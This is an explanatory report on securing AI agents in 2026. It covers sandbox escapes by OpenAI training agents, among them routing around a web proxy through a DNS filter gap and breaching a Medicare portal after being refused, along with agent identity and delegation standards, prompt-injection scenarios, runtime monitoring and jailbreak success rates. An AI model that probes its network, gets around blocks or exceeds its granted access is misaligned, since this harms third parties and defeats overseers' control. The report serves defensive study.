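OpenAI had another failure two months after the first. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's report on a training run in which an agent had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. OpenAI intended the agent to use only an offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, the agent began testing its network access.

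The web proxy blocked the agent's direct attempt to contact a public chatbot. But the environment also used a domain name service, which turns website names into numerical addresses and could reach the public internet. The agent used a gap in OpenAI's filter on this service to send questions to the chatbot. Much as in July, OpenAI had blocked the obvious route but left a supporting service open.

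OpenAI's safety argument for the training run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The agent had reached the internet even though, according to Business Standard, the training already penalised this behaviour.

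The known harm was slight compared with July. More worryingly, OpenAI had already announced two independent layers of network control for high-risk work. After 20 September it said it had added blocks at two layers, either of which would have prevented the access. OpenAI had either not applied the August plan to this environment or overlooked this route, and the published quotations don't make clear which. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it tested the repair.

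### Did containment fail, or was it badly configured?

These events may mean that capable agents can now escape sandboxes, so nobody should rely on one. They may instead mean that the companies built their sandboxes badly, and that well-built ones would have contained the agents.

Anthropic's cases clearly support the second reading. The connections were open, so the incidents did not test whether closed ones would have held, and the company calls them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The September incident also looks like a configuration error, since OpenAI describes a gap in its filtering and mentions no flaw in the software.

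The July incident is harder to classify because it was more than a configuration mistake. Giving many agents access to one service with one shared password was a design choice, and so was restarting the tests within days of a compromise. But the agents also found previously unknown flaws and took over virtual machines that were supposed to contain them. Careful configuration would have removed some of their routes, but the remaining software would still have had flaws.

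What happened in July is limited evidence about ordinary products because of the test conditions. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during these tests can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the harness and system prompt from its products. That figure comes from the company's own preliminary experiments, and it measures how often an agent tries to get out, not whether the sandbox would stop it.

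On balance, poor configuration explains more of the recorded cases than defeated isolation does. This is still a concern, because a persistent agent can try every address, service and password within its reach and may find an error that human testers have missed for months. OpenAI also concludes that one misconfiguration in an otherwise sound environment may be enough. The promise that a sandbox holds whatever the agent decides applies only to the boundary the builder actually set up, which in each of these cases differed from the one they intended.

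On 9 July, a separate network control stopped an agent that had taken over its virtual machine, which shows the value of a second layer that doesn't depend on the first. The incidents also support treating every service an agent can reach as part of the boundary, and testing the routes meant to be closed from inside before a run begins. In every reported case, the agents reached the internet over an existing network path. An environment with no such path would be much harder to leave, but an agent inside it couldn't install software, search the web or answer Alice's email.

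## Giving agents their own identity and limited authority

An assistant that answers Alice's email needs a credential, such as a password, key or token, that the mail server will accept. Some security engineers and standards bodies want to put the main control where services check these credentials. An agent normally needs such a service to read a mailbox or pay a bill, and the service can refuse a harmful request even if the model has obeyed an attacker. Under this approach, each agent has its own identity, a person or organisation is responsible for it, and its access is narrow, temporary and easy to revoke.

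The July attack on Hugging Face gives this view some support. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, OpenAI's agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another. If those credentials had worked only for their rightful holders, the agents couldn't have used them. But the agents also exploited software flaws, which no credential scheme prevents.

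### Authentication, authorisation and delegation

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. Delegation is a recorded grant that lets an agent act for a person or another agent within stated limits.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test that shows why authentication isn't enough. A company assistant could file requests for access to data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself, though nobody had attacked it. The tester's sign-in established who was asking, but not what the assistant could do on the tester's behalf.

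In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the company KloudStax, explains how he would decide whose authority an agent should use. An agent that does a job for the whole business, such as sorting support tickets, acts only as itself. It can read the queue but can change only routing and labels. An agent that does a task for one person, such as an engineer who wants to change the company's servers, also has its own identity, but each request carries the engineer's identity as well. The agent can then do only what both of them may do:

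agent's permissions for this request = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do

The symbol ∩ means the overlap. If a company lets an email assistant only read mail and save drafts, the assistant can't send mail, even for a user who may send it to anyone. The user's permissions also limit the assistant, so an assistant with access to every mailbox in the company can open only those that the employee it is working for may open.

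### From sign-in to log entry

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, describe existing standards that could support this. They work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. OAuth controls access to services by means of tokens, which in this context are small blocks of signed data rather than pieces of text. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth and handles sign-in. SPIFFE, short for Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives running programs cryptographic identities. In a simplified system for the email assistant, they could fit together like this:

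1. The user signs in through OpenID Connect, and the company's identity service issues signed proof of who they are.
2. The assistant proves what it is. Software called SPIRE, which implements SPIFFE, checks the running program and gives it a cryptographic identity.
3. The assistant presents both proofs to an authorisation server and asks for permission to read the user's mail. This step is an OAuth token exchange.
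4. The server checks the request against company policy and issues a short-lived token that names both the user and the assistant.
5. The assistant attaches the token to its call to the mail service.
6. The mail service checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for this service, and that it covers the requested action. It then runs or refuses the call and records both names in its log.

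The table shows the token's main fields in plain words, with illustrative values.

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's authorisation server | Shows who granted the access |
| User | The employee who signed in | Ties the call to a person and their permissions |
| Acting agent | The email assistant | Distinguishes the assistant's calls from the employee's own |
| Audience | The mail service | Makes the token useless at other services |
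| Scope | Read mail | Rules out sending and deleting |
| Expiry | Five minutes after issue | Limits how long a stolen copy works |
| Holder's key | A key that only the assistant has | Stops other programs from using a stolen copy |

The last field needs an OAuth extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP). Without such a binding, the token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it.

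These checks depend on the security of the issuer. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* describes an attack in which foreign actors forged tokens with a stolen signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one US federal agency. Such a token can pass as genuine, so a log may record a user and an agent that had nothing to do with the request. The guidance that CISA and NIST finalised in September 2026 therefore covers protecting signing keys as well as verifying tokens.

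### Shared keys and borrowed logins

Many agents don't work this way. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes people sharing their passwords with agents, and developers giving agents API keys, which are fixed codes for calling a service. Both are quick ways to get an agent working. But an API key doesn't prove who is using it, it gives broad access to the service, and developers often leave it unprotected in a configuration file or log. If ten agents share a key, the service can't tell them apart, and revoking the key to stop one agent stops all ten.

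Thakker entirely rules out letting an agent borrow a person's login, because the agent could then reach everything the person can. If the email assistant used its owner's session to forward the bank statement, the log would also record the owner as the sender. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that such a log can't show whether the employee acted, an agent acted for them, or an agent took an unexpected route to finish its task.

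Some builders keep credentials away from the agent by using a proxy that attaches them to each call. This prevents the agent from leaking a credential, but a poorly designed proxy attaches it to any request, so an attacker who controls the agent can use the credential without stealing it. Thakker recommends a proxy that verifies the agent, obtains a short-lived credential for that call and sends it only to approved destinations. He also warns about refresh tokens, which a program can exchange for new access tokens. An agent that holds one has a long-lived credential, even if each access token expires within minutes.

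### The confused deputy

An agent that uses a shared administrator account can easily become a confused deputy. The service checks the account's permissions, which allow almost any action. Anyone who can influence the agent can then use those permissions, even if the service would refuse the same request from them directly.

Biometric Update works through an example in which an employee called Emily asks an assistant for access to view a dashboard. With an administrator account, the assistant could grant access to anyone. The safer design gives it authority for one action:

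1. The system identifies Emily from her sign-in, finds the exact dashboard and checks that she may request access to it.
2. The assistant shows her the request it is going to submit.
3. When she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the single permitted action, which is to submit one request for viewing access.
4. The request system accepts one submission that matches the record. A different dashboard or level of access needs a new confirmation, and unused authority expires.

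The confirmation has to come from Emily, so the agent must not be able to press the approval button itself. For riskier requests, the system can require something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey device.

Naming both parties in the token stops Emily from using the assistant to get something she isn't allowed to have, but the bank-statement attack can still succeed. In that attack, the user has every right to read and send the statement. The instruction comes from Alice's email, and the token has no field for where an instruction came from. The mail service would receive a request with a valid token from a real user's real assistant, so the theft succeeds if the token allows sending to any address.

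### Chains of agents

Delegation is harder when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the user asks the assistant to arrange a meeting with Alice. The assistant gives the job to a calendar agent, which asks another company's booking agent to reserve a room. If each agent passes on the token it received, the booking agent may end up with access to the user's mail, and an attacker could steal the token from any agent along the way. If each agent uses only its own credential, the company that owns the room may have no record of which user requested it.

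Existing OAuth methods can handle one party acting for another, according to NHI Management Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*. When agent A delegates to B and B then calls C, the record of who is responsible and what they authorised can break up along the chain. A safe system would let permissions only stay the same or shrink at each step:

user's grant ⊇ assistant's permissions ⊇ calendar agent's permissions ⊇ booking agent's permissions

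Here ⊇ means that the left set includes everything in the right set. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification that aims to carry authorisation details along a chain and reduce authority at each handover.

When a chain crosses company boundaries, the user's company also has to trust the booking company to identify its agents correctly and protect its keys. Narrowing a token's permissions doesn't remove this dependency, because the partner could still issue tokens to the wrong agents. In a comment on NIST's post, the company Hushmesh argues that these dependencies accumulate as more organisations join the chain, and that improving existing identity systems won't be enough. The problem it describes is real, but Hushmesh has a commercial interest in this argument because it is developing an alternative.

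### NIST's ten design tenets

NIST's identity project began in February 2026 with the paper by Booth and colleagues, which asked for comments on how to apply existing standards to agents. It received more than 600 responses. On 27 October, Booth, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published ten principles with colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises what the ten tenets require between them:

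- Each agent has an accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- What the agent may do stays separate from what it decides to attempt.
- A tamper-evident record, which the agent can't alter, captures its actions.

Keeping an agent's permissions separate from its decisions is the most direct defense against prompt injection. Planted text may lead a model to treat more access as necessary for its task, but that should not affect the access it receives. Fixed rules outside the model, like those CaMeL and Progent apply to tool calls, can determine its access instead.

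NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient", meaning that an organisation shouldn't rely only on safeguards around the model's behaviour, but it doesn't claim that identity is sufficient either. According to Biometric Update, stopping a confused-deputy attack takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions. Organisations would apply the tenets according to the risk of the agent's work, its surroundings, and the tools and data it can use.

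NIST also acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. In its August post, it identifies consumer agents and human approval as two of the weak areas. A shop or bank has little control over a customer's own agent and may mistake it for the customer, especially if the customer has shared a password. The FIDO standards body is looking at credentials that tie an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage. For human approval, NIST says governing standards may not exist.

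The tenets are a starting point for design work. The February paper covered only agents inside organisations, and NIST has since added consumer uses. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, says in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* that standards are normally much more mature when his team begins this kind of project. Respondents disagreed over whether to adapt existing standards or make a more radical change, and the larger group favoured adapting them. NIST plans to build demonstrations and then publish a practice guide. Neither the February paper nor the August post measures how many attacks these controls stop, so for now the argument for them relies on how they work and on long experience with stolen and shared credentials.

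### The state of the standards

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a common way to find and use outside tools and data. Booth and colleagues report that, as of February 2026, MCP used OAuth as its main way to authorise agents and followed the draft of OAuth 2.1, a newer version of the standard. An MCP connection can therefore use limited tokens, but someone still has to choose suitable limits.

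MCP also lets a system request more information from the user during a task. This is useful when instructions are unclear, but a hostile or badly designed system could use it to ask for a password. NIST notes that the protocol warns against using the feature to request sensitive information.

Several other standards address particular gaps, and the table groups them by what they contribute. Its information comes from NIST's August post and Biometric Update's account of Emily's request.

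| Standard | What it contributes | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth Token Exchange | Lets an agent act for a user under its own name | Existing standard |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Limits access to one action on one resource | Existing standard |
| DPoP | Ties a token to the program that holds the right key | Available |
| AuthZEN | Gives services a common way to consult a separate policy system | Specification available |
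| WIMSE | Extends program identities across several systems | Emerging |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry and narrow authority along a chain | Emerging |

The available standards cover much of what a company needs when one agent acts for one employee. They are least settled for work that passes between several agents or systems. Even where a standard exists, a service may not support it. In its response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) says that identity systems in practice provide less fine-grained control than people and agents expect.

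Separate identities also need upkeep. John Fiske, who chairs the digital identity risk group at the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry body, warns that identities can remain after an agent is retired and that attackers could exploit unused credentials. He also describes "identity drift", in which an agent gains new abilities while its level of trust stays the same. People can copy agents in large numbers, and some agents exist for only seconds, so manual record-keeping won't be practical. A standard called SCIM can automate creating, updating and removing identities, but someone still has to decide when an agent should lose its access.

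### A read-only token for the email assistant

To have the assistant summarise Alice's email and draft a reply, the company could issue a token that allows it to read mail and save drafts but not send anything. Suppose the assistant follows the planted order. It can search for the bank statement because the token covers reading, but the mail service blocks its attempt to forward the statement because the token doesn't cover sending. A network allowlist can't distinguish sending mail from reading it or saving drafts. The assistant can still save the draft reply. The same limit applies if the assistant overreaches without a planted order.

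The token does not completely protect the statement, which is in the assistant's prompt after the search. If the assistant also has a web tool, it could send account details to an attacker's server by including them in a web address it requests. The mail service couldn't refuse that request because it wouldn't pass through the service. The assistant could also copy the details into the draft to Alice, and a careless user might send it.

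A narrower token would stop the attack earlier. With a Rich Authorization Request, the company could limit the assistant to the latest message from Alice, so the search for the statement would fail too. The mail service would have to be able to enforce such a detailed limit. Traditional tokens tend to grant only broad permissions, such as reading the whole mailbox.

### When a hijacked agent has valid permission

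The read-only token works because the task doesn't involve sending. If the user asks the assistant to send the reply, it needs permission to send, and an attacker can try to use that permission. Thakker accepts that neither short-lived credentials nor proxies stop a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate access. A short expiry gives little protection against an attack that takes seconds. Stronger authentication doesn't help either, since the assistant is the program it claims to be. A reader commenting on NIST's post objects that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there.

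Supporters reply that permissions should match the task instead of the agent's general role. In FedScoop's example, an agent summarises documents for a purchasing specialist. The specialist can open several repositories and edit records, but the agent needs only read access to one set of documents. The email assistant could likewise get permission to send only one message, to Alice, within the next ten minutes. The order to forward the statement to an outside address would then fail, even though the assistant has permission to send mail.

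This reply is convincing when the harmful action differs from the authorised one in a way that a service can check, but weaker when the two look alike. A token for one message to Alice, like a Progent rule that allows email to her, doesn't restrict what the message contains, so the message could still include the bank statement. A token for a single payment to a named account prevents the assistant from changing the account later, but if the account number came from Alice's email, the user may confirm the wrong one at the start.

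Someone also has to define the task precisely enough to turn it into permissions. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. Another comment on NIST's post describes an agent that switches tools, delegates work and finds a new data source along the way. Each authorisation may be valid, yet the agent may no longer be doing what the user wanted. Asking the user to approve every change would bring back the habit of approving without reading. NIST mentions a possible improvement, having the user approve a "flight plan" for the agent's actions, but this suits predictable tasks better than open-ended ones.

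Identity controls therefore protect some assistants much better than others. An assistant that only drafts replies can work with very little authority, but one that runs the whole mailbox needs most of the access a thief would want. Even a token limited to what that job requires leaves much of this access open to anyone who hijacks the assistant.

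## Monitoring agents at run time and responding to incidents

Supporters of runtime monitoring expect some attacks to get past every other defence, including attacks that use only the access an agent needs for its job. Nobody can list every harmful action in advance, especially for an agent that chooses its own steps. Defenders therefore have to see what agents do, stop them quickly and reconstruct what happened.

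Several governments have taken up this argument. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) assumes that "incidents are inevitable" and concludes that organisations need to improve detection as well as prevention. It adds that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident has spread may have to shut down far more than necessary. In May 2026, security agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK advised organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. The newsletter TinyFish quotes them as recommending "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

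Existing plans for handling security incidents don't quite fit agents. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) says they assume a human adversary who steals a password and moves from one system to another. An agent may have a valid credential from the start. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that an agent may also act too fast for the people carrying out the plan.

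### Where the evidence comes from

An agent can leave traces in six kinds of record. The table shows what each would contain if the email assistant obeyed the order in Alice's email and forwarded the bank statement.

| Source | What it records | Traces of the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Model text | The prompt, the model's reasoning and its answers | The planted order, and perhaps a plan to obey it |
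| Tool calls | Each call, its arguments and its result, including refused calls | A search for the statement, then a message to an outside address |
| Host | Programs that ran and files that changed | Probably nothing unusual |
| Network | Addresses contacted and the amount of data sent | An ordinary connection to the mail server |
| Identity | Tokens issued and where programs used them | A valid token for the user's own assistant |
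| Service | Requests the mail server received and what it did | A sent message, with its recipient and attachment |

No single source is enough here. The network and identity records look normal, and the mail server's log doesn't show why the assistant sent the message. The model's text may show why, although a model's written reasoning isn't always reliable. Comparing sources can also reveal problems that aren't visible in either one alone. For example, if the mail server recorded a message that matches no tool call, another program may be using the assistant's token.

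Another advantage of service logs is that they usually belong to someone other than the agent's operator. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a dormant German site for software developers. OpenAI had not publicly disclosed the episode. Someone had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history.

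A complete log of the email assistant would contain copies of the user's mail, possibly including the bank statement, so the log itself would be worth stealing. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile this logging with their privacy and data-retention duties before an incident happens.

### From a record to an investigation

For the email assistant, the response to an incident could run as follows:

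1. The harness, the identity service and the mail server write time-stamped logs that the assistant can't alter.
2. Monitoring software uses past runs to build a baseline of normal behaviour. When the user asks for a draft reply, the assistant usually reads one or two messages and saves one draft.
3. The software raises an alert when a run departs from the baseline. A search for a bank statement during a drafting task is unusual.
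4. The harness suspends the run before the next tool call and keeps a copy of the prompt and logs.
5. The identity service revokes the assistant's token, in case another program has a copy.
6. Investigators trace the search back to Alice's email, find out whether anything left the mailbox, and check whether other assistants have read the same message.

A baseline can reveal harm that a single request does not show. If Alice's email gives a false account number, nothing in the message proves it, but earlier payments to Alice went to a different account. People do change banks, so it is sensible to ask the user to confirm the number with Alice by another route. A baseline works best when behaviour is regular. DSEwiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so even a simple count would have flagged 17,000 posts. The software has much less to compare with when a general-purpose assistant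 does something different every day.

Revocation is harder when someone else issued the credential. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. It describes a leak at OpenCode that exposed some users' keys for outside AI providers. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the provider can cancel such a key, and the account holder who would request this may not know that the key has leaked.

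Robert Saul, who runs the incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argues that organisations should do most of this work before an incident. Saul (2026) tells them to list every key, account and delegation token an AI system uses, map where its data goes, and write down how it tends to fail. They should also decide in advance which parts they can isolate without stopping the business, and work out what they would lose by doing nothing. Without the list of tokens, a team that suspends the email assistant might not know which ones to revoke.

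### Monitoring that blocks and monitoring that reports

A monitor can block an action only if the harness waits for its verdict before running the tool call. A monitor that runs afterwards can only report what the agent did. A report on the search for the bank statement could still prevent the theft if a person or program suspends the run before the assistant sends the message. A report on the sent message comes too late, because the user can't retrieve an email from a stranger's mailbox. Revoking the token at that point only prevents further thefts.

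Checker models and fixed rules also block single calls. A monitor can also use the history of the current run and other runs, so it can react to a pattern that no individual call reveals. But waiting for the monitor slows the agent down, and false alarms interrupt legitimate work. A builder might therefore have the monitor block on a few clear signs and only report weaker ones.

Delaying irreversible actions gives people more time to respond to an alert. If the mail server held messages to new addresses for ten minutes, an alert within that time could still stop the theft. This is one practical way to provide the reversibility that the five governments recommend. The delay does little harm when a reply can wait, but it doesn't suit an agent whose work is urgent.

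A monitoring system also needs a working way to stop the agent. In OpenAI's incident of 20 September, the automatic shutdown failed, so the system could only report on the agent until staff stepped in.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose agents take one million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful actions (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

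| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

share of alarms that are real = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

More than 99% of alarms are false, even though the detector sounds accurate, because there are almost 10,000 harmless actions for every harmful one. At five minutes per alarm, one person would need about 21 working weeks to check them all.

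A million actions is a realistic workload. According to Lebanon24, BeyondTrust counted about 1.28 million commands from coding agents in four weeks. At a 1% false-positive rate, those commands would produce around 460 false alarms a day. Harm may also be rarer than in the example. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six with break-ins. A detector with the same error rates, applied to whole runs, would have raised about 1,410 false alarms to find them.

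Catching every harmful action would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 harmless actions.

Judging whole tasks instead of single actions could also reduce the load. If each task takes ten actions and the 100 harmful actions fall in different tasks, the same error rates give 95 real alarms and 999 false ones, so nearly 9% are real. But a verdict on a whole task may arrive after the harm. Another option is to have a second, slower check review the single-action alarms before a person sees them. If it removed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, about 90 real and 100 false alarms would remain. This assumes the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, which is optimistic if both rely on similar models.

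A canary avoids much of the problem. It is a decoy, such as a file or password that no legitimate task needs, so almost any use of it deserves attention. In the mailbox, it could be a fake bank statement that the assistant has no reason to open. But a canary provides no information about an agent that never touches it.

AI can help with the remaining alarms. Hugging Face said its own AI was integral to detecting and investigating the July attack by OpenAI's agents, according to Scientific American.

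### The US practices of October 2026

Specific guidance on monitoring agents has been scarce. In March 2026, NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after deployment. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The practices are mainly for organisations that run highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but companies that deploy agents can use them too. They build on *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's incident response framework for all kinds of computer systems.

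The table follows the National Law Review's account of the five phases.

| Phase | Practices | Examples of what operators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Organisational readiness | Limit access and network addresses; hold drills; start a run only when leadership accepts the risk |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Define each agent's scope; watch the model, harness, host and network; place canaries |
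| Respond | 5. Evidence<br>6. Shutdown | Keep logs, model weights and refused tool calls; stop affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment before restart | Rebuild from known-good copies; replay the incident to test whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties<br>9. Government<br>10. The public | Share timelines and transcripts; report near-misses as well as incidents |

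The agencies expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, which fits the record of that summer. They also want operators to have a shutdown policy for monitor failures. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that this covers both outages and tampering. By contrast, if Claude Code's sandbox fails to start, commands run without it by default. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that the agencies also recommend using several monitoring models, ideally from different families, to check one another.

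The practices apply to what the agencies call an "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies must now use for AI in official communications, according to Executive Gov. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed, and those actions compromise the operator's limits on its task or the means of human oversight.

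This definition excludes prompt injection. If the email assistant forwards the bank statement because of the order in Alice's email, the theft is not a control incident, because an adversary gave the order. If the assistant searches the mailbox without any such order and sends a confidential message to Alice, that could be a control incident. This is the same distinction as the one between hijacked and overreaching agents, and it helps the operator decide afterwards whether to look for an attacker or correct the agent.

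The distinction is harder to apply during an incident. According to the BeyondTrust article that Lebanon24 summarises, responders usually don't know why an agent acted, but they can establish its identity, its permissions and what it did. Suspending the run and revoking the token are the right first steps in either case. A company that followed the October practices only for confirmed control incidents would lose time working out which kind of incident it had.

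### Missing identity records

The agencies tell operators to monitor four layers: the model, harness, host and network. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the omission of identity. The omission matters most when someone else's agent enters an organisation's systems, because the organisation can't read that agent's reasoning or tool calls and must rely on its own records of who signed in and what they requested. The agent's operator also needs identity records to find every place where the agent used a stolen password.

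Parnes is chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, so both he and BeyondTrust have a commercial interest in the subject. The criticism is fair for the list of layers, but the agencies address identity elsewhere, recommending least privilege in the first phase and credential revocation in the third. They give no clear instruction to watch how agents use their credentials between those two points.

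Adding identity records would still leave gaps. An agent that exploits a flaw in a public website may never sign in, as happened in Australia in June 2026.

### The Medicare portal breach

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health body. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on its server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, listed others and created a small test file.

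The portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. The delays were more serious than the known loss of data. The table combines dates from Information Age and Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (early 19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
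| 11 August | OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for reporting security flaws | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email in a daily check | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 89 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 98 |

The breach went undetected for the first 54 days. OpenAI had kept the records but had not analysed them in time, so its monitoring identified the breach only long after it had ended. Services Australia had not detected it with its own systems either. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

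Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that blocks had been telling the agent "no" and that it found a way around them (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). During a run, a monitor could flag this kind of sequence, in which refused requests are followed by unusual ones to another government site. This is also a reason to keep a record of refused tool calls, as the October practices recommend.

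During the next 30 days, OpenAI knew about the breach but wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, Kwon told the inquiry. He accepted that it should have sent partial information sooner. Better monitoring would not have shortened this delay, because the company had already detected the breach. After the email arrived, it went unread for almost 36 hours, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard of the incident.

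OpenAI says it has since become much faster at notifying victims. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's evidence that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. He said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. This is one case, described by the company itself, and the alarm didn't keep the agent out of the state's system. Still, a victim told within two days rather than 84 has a much better chance of closing the flaw before someone else uses it.

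Searching old records is a poor substitute for monitoring agents as they run, because it cannot prevent the incidents it finds. By October, OpenAI was using about 7,000 dedicated graphics processors to review some 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, according to Information Age. It had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The review was still worth doing, since many of those organisations may not have known an agent had been in their systems.

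In November, the Australian government accepted a recommendation to make AI companies report such incidents, but its announcement gave no deadlines or penalties, according to Infobae. In the US, a Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. A similar limit in Australia, counted from discovery, would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach by 14 August, rather than on 10 September, when it did. The limit would not have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to notice the breach.

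## Is a defence that sometimes fails good enough?

Training, checker models and monitoring all miss some attacks, and the companies that build them admit it. Some security specialists say a defence that usually works offers little protection, because an attacker can retry until it fails. Others reply that security can only reduce risk, and that a defence is worth having if it makes attacks slower, more expensive or easier to notice.

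Willison (2025) takes the first position in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. Anthropic had just announced that the model was harder to trick than any competitor. Willison noted that single attempts still worked about one time in 20, and advised builders to assume that a motivated attacker will find a way through. Anthropic presented its results as progress rather than a solution, and it expects determined attackers with enough time to do better than its tests suggest. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, calls the improvement dramatic but still tells users to plan to contain the damage. The post also suggests that agents are fairly safe for now mainly because few people are trying hard to attack them.

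A public challenge in June 2026 supports the case for fallible defences. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people took part, and all 6,000 attempts failed. If the attempts had been independent, this would put the success rate below about 0.05%, at 95% confidence. They probably weren't, since many people will have tried similar ideas against the same set-up. The volume of messages also led Google to suspend the assistant's account, so heavy retrying can attract attention. Willison (2026) accepts that training now makes prompt injection much harder, but he still wouldn't use such an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

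Much of the dispute depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose the user of the email assistant receives one hostile message a week, and each has an independent 5% chance of working. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 93%. Reducing the success rate to 0.2% lowers that chance to 10%, which is a large benefit for an ordinary user. With 100 hostile messages a week, a theft within the year is almost certain even at 0.2%.

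An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. Anthropic notes that a single set of instructions planted on a public web page could reach every agent that reads the page. If 10,000 agents read it and 0.2% follow the instructions, the attacker can expect about 20 successes without targeting any agent twice.

### What happens over repeated attempts

Anthropic's 2025 results for Claude Opus 4.5 show that attacks succeed more often when attackers can keep trying. Gray Swan's test of tool-using agents combined indirect injections with direct ones and with jailbreaks, which try to get a model past its safety rules. Attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases at one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. Indirect injections alone succeeded less often. Narisetty and colleagues cite the combined figures as results for indirect injection in coding, but Anthropic reports coding separately,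 with much lower rates.

If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the formula for repeated attempts would give:

1 − (1 − 0.047)^10 ≈ 38%
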